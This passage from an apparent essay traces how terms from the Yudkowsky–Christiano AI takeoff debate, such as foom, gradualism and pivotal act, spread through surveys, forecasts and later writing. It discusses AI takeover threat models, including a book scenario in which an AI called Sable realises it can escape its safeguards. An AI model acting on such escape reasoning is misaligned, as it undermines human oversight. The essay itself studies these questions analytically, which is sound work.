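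Respondents moved towards Yudkowsky, as Harth reported. One commenter thought Harth had the direction backwards, because the note introducing the results gave 1 as Yudkowsky's end of the scale. On the form respondents filled in, 1 was Christiano's end. The only error was a sentence in the note, and a correction soon followed.

The mean is probably the better guide to how far readers moved. It rose by 0.86 across 35 people, a net total of 30 steps. The median can move further than the mean if a few people near the middle change their answers. Alexander gives only the median in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, which makes the shift look more than twice as large.

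The respondents were also unusual in that they had read a very long log, gone on to the comments and clicked a link there. One of them wondered how this had affected the result. Most had probably finished the log before they found the survey, so they would have given their "before" rating from memory.

One reader had expected little change in opinion, or perhaps a slight move towards Christiano. Another asked why anyone would move that way, since Christiano "made almost no arguments" in the log and Yudkowsky made many. Christiano had mostly described what he and Yudkowsky each believed, hoping to find something to bet on.

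Another objection was that people tend to move towards whatever they have just read. Someone who starts a text by Yudkowsky already knows that it will argue for his view, so if they are consistent, only arguments that are better or worse than expected should change their mind. One reader said that by this standard the log should have moved them away from Yudkowsky overall because, despite its new arguments for his side, it was less convincing than they would have expected.

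Some reactions would not show up on a nine-point scale. One person found the log so confusing that they had not changed their mind. Another thought Yudkowsky was avoiding bets and making his theory unfalsifiable, but had mostly expected this. A reader who sided with Yudkowsky thought he was largely repeating what he had argued in 2008 and 2013, but became less sure of this criticism after seeing how much other people had changed their views.

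All 35 survey respondents were reacting to the log. No comparable survey seems to exist for readers of Sotala, Alexander or McDougall, although many people know the debates only through texts like theirs. A useful survey would record people's views first, then give some the log and others a summary.

### The doubling test on Metaculus

Alexander's other evidence came from Metaculus, where forecasters have been estimating since March 2018 how likely it is that world output will double in four years before it first doubles in one, as Christiano predicts. When Alexander wrote in April 2022, they put the chance at 69%. He reported that the figure had fallen by about four points after the debate, and thought this suggested that some people "got won over" to Yudkowsky's view.

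The forecast has since fallen much further. Metaculus' *Will there be a complete 4 year interval in which world output* (2018) stood at 57% in April 2025, with 221 forecasters. That is 12 points below the figure Alexander gave, a drop three times as large as the one he noticed. But forecasters had three years of AI news to react to after the debate. They also had other news to react to during the winter of the debate, so even the first four-point drop may have had little to do with Yudkowsky's arguments.

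A lower figure doesn't necessarily mean agreement with Yudkowsky, either, because a forecaster could lose confidence in the four-year doubling and still think a foom very unlikely. Christiano wrote in a comment that he gave about 30% to a fast takeoff by the doubling test, but only 10–20% to the crazier kind of world that Yudkowsky imagined, so at least a third of that 30% was for milder takeoffs.

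Many forecasters also doubt that growth like this will come soon. WilliamKiely (2020), in *Will there be a 4 year interval in which world output doubles*, asked whether output would double over any four-year period before 2050. In October 2025, 92 forecasters put the chance at 43%. A one-year doubling would normally count too, because output would also have doubled over the four years ending with it, so these forecasters thought it more likely than not that neither would happen before 2050. The same page showed the doubling test still at 57%, with only one more forecaster than in April.

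### Where the terms came from

Words are easier to trace than opinions, but a word's continued use doesn't show where people learned it. Someone who writes "foom" in 2025 may have got it from the 2008 posts, Sotala, Alexander or a friend. A citation would be better evidence, as would a detail that appears only in a summary, such as the company with no sales department that McDougall took from Alexander.

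In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), Byrnes uses "free energy" for unexploited opportunities that an AI could use to gain power, such as computer chips that nobody has secured. He credits the idea to "Eliezer via Paul Christiano", so it went from one participant to another without a summary in between.

The table gives the origin of each framing and what a summariser did with it.

| Framing | Where it came from | What a summariser did with it |
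|---|---|---|
| Foom | Yudkowsky, in the 2008 debate | Sotala put it in the title of his draft |
| Fast and slow takeoff | Earlier writing; Christiano redefined the terms in 2018 | Alexander built an essay around them |
| Gradualism | Yudkowsky and Christiano both used "gradualist" in 2021 | Alexander presented Christiano as Hanson's successor |
| Tool and agent | Earlier writing, including Drexler's | Alexander used the pair to explain Ngo |
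| Optimist and pessimist | Ordinary words | Shah put them in the title of a newsletter |
| Pivotal act | Yudkowsky and others, years before the logs | Alexander explained it to general readers |
| Catastrophist | Tallinn, in a 2021 log | McDougall made it the name of one side |
| Sparse World Hypothesis | Yudkowsky, in a 2021 log | McDougall covered the argument behind it |

No summariser coined any of these terms. Alexander and Shah had the most influence on the two pairs of opposites, tool/agent and optimist/pessimist, because they applied these labels to people who had described themselves differently.

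### Foom without self-improvement

Byrnes still uses "foom" for a takeoff that is both sudden and local, but he no longer includes recursive self-improvement in its meaning. He expects superintelligence to come from a new kind of AI that works more like the human brain, not from larger language models. He explains the difference with a formula from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*:

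rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort that goes into improving the AI, and recalcitrance is how hard the AI is to improve. Some people who expect language models to reach superintelligence also predict a sharp takeoff. They think improvement is hard and getting harder, but that the effort will grow faster than the difficulty as AIs take over the research. Byrnes thinks improvement will be easy once somebody finds the right design, so a takeoff would be sharp even if the effort stayed the same.

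He guesses that getting such an AI from its first impressive results to superintelligence would take 0 to 30 person-years of research, spread over at most two years. AIs might speed up the end of the process by doing research themselves, but he thinks the critical part would already be over by the time an AI was that good at research. He says he disagrees with Yudkowsky about this.

One commenter under the essay, who expects a slower takeoff, gave about a 3% chance to a much narrower version of "foom". In it, a small team with less computing power than 32 of Nvidia's H100 chips turns an unimpressive system into a superintelligence in under two weeks, before any better-equipped group has built a powerful AI. This definition doesn't include self-improvement either. The commenter and Byrnes could give very different probabilities for "foom" partly because the commenter allows two weeks for it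 and Byrnes allows two years.

Byrnes estimates that more than 95% of people working on AI alignment, safety and governance think language models are on a smooth path to superintelligence. He says most alignment researchers regard the old "foom" scenario as extremely unlikely or already falsified. If he is right, many more people now know the word than believe in what it describes. His essay is evidence that the word is still in use, but not that a summary kept it in use, because he cites Yudkowsky's 2013 report, Christiano's "Takeoff Speeds" and the 2021 log directly.

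### Fast, slow, sharp and smooth

The terms "fast" and "slow" takeoff are older than the 2021 debate and used to mean something else. AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020) gives Bostrom's 2014 definitions, in which a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. Christiano's "slow" takeoff would be moderate by these definitions.

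Christiano's test compares the lengths of successive doublings of world output. AI Impacts searched history for times when output doubled without first completing a doubling over a period four times as long. It found one such doubling between 4000 and 3000 BC, and most likely another between 10,000 and 4000 BC. A fast takeoff by this test would be the first in about five thousand years, but it could still be far slower than anything Bostrom called fast.

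*A slow takeoff might still look fast*, a post on LessWrong, calls the doubling test "one common definition" of a slow takeoff but warns that it can mislead, because AI could develop gradually and still have little effect on the economy until just before transforming it. Suppose the rest of the economy stays at 100 units while the AI part grows tenfold every year, from 0.00125 units to 12.5 after four years and 125 after five. Total output grows by about 12.5% over the first four years and then doubles in the fifth. Under the doubling test, this is a fast takeoff, although AI grew at the same rate throughout.

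Byrnes prefers the terms "sharp" and "smooth" takeoff, which put more weight on the shape of the change. He quotes the doubling test as an example of what people who expect a smooth takeoff have in mind. The test has therefore lasted, but he uses it mainly to describe the other side's view, not as something the two sides might bet on.

### Collier and her critics

The longest recent argument about these terms followed Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Clara Collier reviewed it that September in the magazine Asterisk, under the title *More Was Possible*. She defined foom as a feedback loop in which AIs improve themselves until a single AI exceeds all humans put together. She defined fast takeoff as rapid, sharp progress from below human level to above it on most intellectual tasks, a definition that doesn't depend on economic output. She called fast takeoff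 "a key plank" of MIRI's earlier arguments and complained that the book gives it only two sentences in the introduction.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that humanity will get only one chance to align a superintelligence, and so can't learn from its mistakes. Collier thought this argument assumed that present AIs were too different from a superintelligence for people to learn much about it from them. If progress is continuous, even if fairly fast, people can practise on weaker systems first. Yudkowsky had replied to an earlier version of her review that his arguments did not depend on a fast takeoff, but she disagreed.

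A MIRI researcher wrote a long rebuttal on LessWrong, and Clara Collier answered it in the comments. The researcher denied that foom was "a key plank" of the argument, although Collier had used those words about fast takeoff. In the book's story, an AI that can't improve itself much still defeats humanity. The researcher said Yudkowsky and Soares wrote it this way to show that their argument doesn't need an intelligence explosion.

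The researcher compared the problem to deflecting an asteroid that astronomers have only just noticed. Earlier space missions would have taught people a lot that was useful for deflecting it. But even if nothing about the task was new, they would have only one chance, because failure would kill everyone. The researcher also argued that continuous progress needn't be slow. The scenario AI 2027 extended existing trends and still arrived at an intelligence explosion.

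Collier conceded part of this. In earlier drafts she had tried to distinguish between foom, intelligence explosion, fast takeoff and radical discontinuity, but she then used "the most extreme formulation", which she agreed was inaccurate. She still thought the book's story needed a radical discontinuity. In the story, a company leaves an AI called Sable to think overnight, and it realises that it can escape its safeguards. Another commenter replied that Sable was only better at things earlier models had already tried, and quoted a passage in which AIs have similar thoughts as early as 2024.

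She suspected the real crux was whether gradualism gives people more than one chance. She doubted that there is any fixed level of intelligence at which an AI can take over the world. AIs might be better than human experts for a long time without being able to defeat everyone, and the outcome would depend on how people responded. Even a very intelligent AI might need slow laboratory experiments to design a pathogen, for example. She claimed only that gradual progress gave people a reasonable chance, not that it would make them safe, and she thought the book had not ruled out that chance.

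One commenter defended her original view that the argument depends on foom, using an analogy with genetic engineering. If parents could give their children better and better genes, she argued, enhanced people would gradually gain wealth and positions of power. No one would create "the superhuman" at a single moment, and people could correct mistakes along the way. She expected AI to gain control in much the same way.

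The most helpful reply replaced the question of speed with the idea of a "sufficiently critical try", meaning an attempt to align an AI so powerful that people lose control of the world if the attempt fails. A gradualist can say that no such attempt will happen because people will be able to contain each failure, or accept that one will happen and argue that people will be much better prepared by then. Both answers are about safety, and Christiano's doubling test can't show which is right.

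Gradualism has changed meaning here. In 2021 it was mainly a view about how AI would arrive, not about safety. The MIRI researcher uses "Gradualism" as a heading for the hope that slow progress will leave time to learn how to control AI. Another commenter complained that people use it as an excuse to avoid hard engineering problems. Raemon had made a similar complaint in a comment that Alexander quoted in 2022, saying that some people nod along with Christiano to believe in "a rosier world", though the later commenter may not have read it.

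Collier and the MIRI researcher both mention Alexander's opinion of the book, but not his essays on the debates. At the end of her review, Collier tells newcomers who want Yudkowsky's real argument to "just read his old blog posts", despite their length and style. She was comparing the posts with his new book, but readers who followed her advice would also skip the summaries.

### Optimists, tools and pivotal acts

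People who call others optimists about AI still tend to qualify the word, as Shah did by putting it in quotation marks. Collier writes of "(relative) optimists", who think future AIs will be similar enough to present ones for today's safety work to be useful. Byrnes also uses quotation marks, and applies the word to researchers who put the chance of catastrophe at about 50% or less. He calls such estimates "bizarrely over-optimistic" in *Foom & Doom 2*. Someone who thought AI had a 40% chance of killing everyone would be an optimist by this standard, so the word describes how a person's views compare with Byrnes's more than how hopeful they are.

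A commenter under *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026*, a post about Yudkowsky's 2022 list, used "optimistic" differently, to describe a bias caused by someone's job. The commenter granted that people who work for AI companies have incentives to be "delusionally optimistic", but thought MIRI should then find it easy to beat them in technical debates. Words this common can't be traced to Shah's newsletter without a citation.

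The meanings of "tool" and "agent" have moved closer together. Alexander had presented tools and agents as opposites, but a commenter in the 2025 exchange described a range of possible AIs, from "a collection of tool AI agents" through an agent pursuing goals to a full self that protects its own identity as people do. The commenter treats even the tools as agents of a sort and the differences as a matter of degree, which is closer to what Ngo had argued in the log than to Alexander's explanation of it.

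"Pivotal act" has kept its meaning better than most of these terms. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes is pessimistic about most plans for using AI to protect people from AI. He thinks the few plausible ones resemble what Yudkowsky and others were discussing "a decade ago", and he names pivotal acts first. This dates the idea to well before the 2021 logs.

Byrnes also credits Alexander with the observation that a pivotal act would feel quite different to people living through the scenario. Of these recent cases, this one comes closest to showing that a summariser influenced one of the terms. But it shows only that Byrnes took a remark about pivotal acts from Alexander, since he associates the idea itself with Yudkowsky.

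### Terms that did not catch on

Byrnes, Collier and her critics don't use "catastrophist", McDougall's ambiguous label for people who expect a sudden change. Byrnes calls himself a "foom & doomer", which is clearer because it has separate words for the sudden change and the disaster.

"Sparse World Hypothesis", Yudkowsky's name for his claim about exceptional people, is also missing from these few recent texts. This is weak evidence that nobody uses the term, since people can discuss takeoff without it, but a term as widespread as "foom" would probably have come up.

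One idea from these debates has lasted under a different name. In 2021 Yudkowsky argued that there is a core of generality, which GPT-3 lacked, and Byrnes now argues that there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence", which language models lack. Byrnes cites some of the same evidence, including the small size of the human genome and how little evolution separates people from chimpanzees. He adds that the cortex, the brain's outer layer, consists of about 100 million similar repeating units, which he takes to suggest that it relies mostly on one fairly simple learning method.
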